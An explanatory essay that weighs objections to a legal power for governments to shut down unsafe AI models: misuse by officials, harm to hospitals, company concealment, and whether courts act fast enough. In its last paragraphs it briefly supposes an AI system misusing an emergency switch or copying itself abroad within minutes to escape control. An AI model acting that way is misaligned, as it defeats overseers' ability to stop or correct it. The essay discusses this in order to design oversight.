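The most serious objection is that officials could use the power against a company they disliked, or announce a vague danger and demand concessions for lifting the order. Terms such as "loss of control" are broad enough to allow this. But the government has already taken two models offline without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic objected to that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process. A narrow statute with independent review could make misuse harder than it is now.

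A shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the AI. Hospitals might lose software they use to treat patients, and other countries might lose a service they cannot replace. Four days after the June directive, the MP Chi Onwurah cited it in the Commons as an example of how foreign decisions can put British public services at risk, according to Westminster Brief. The American bill partly addresses this by having officials consider moving essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI.

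Hackers or an AI system might misuse a remote switch built for emergencies. In the same debate, MPs raised a similar worry that Chinese-made buses and other equipment contained hidden kill switches that a hostile government could use. Requiring someone at the site to confirm the order would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would make a shutdown slower and easier for the operator to obstruct.

A shutdown power might also discourage companies from reporting problems. A company that fears losing its most valuable model could describe a serious incident as a minor one, or move its research to a country with weaker laws. Penalties for concealment would help only if regulators had another way to learn about incidents, such as inspectors or protected whistleblowers.

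Finally, opponents can argue that courts already have enough power. This is reasonable if the danger develops over several days and the company obeys judges. It is less convincing if an AI system can copy itself to another country in 27 minutes, but an official who needed three hours to issue an order would also be too late. A new authority would therefore help most if officials could act on strong warning signs before the system escaped, although the evidence of danger would be easiest to dispute then.
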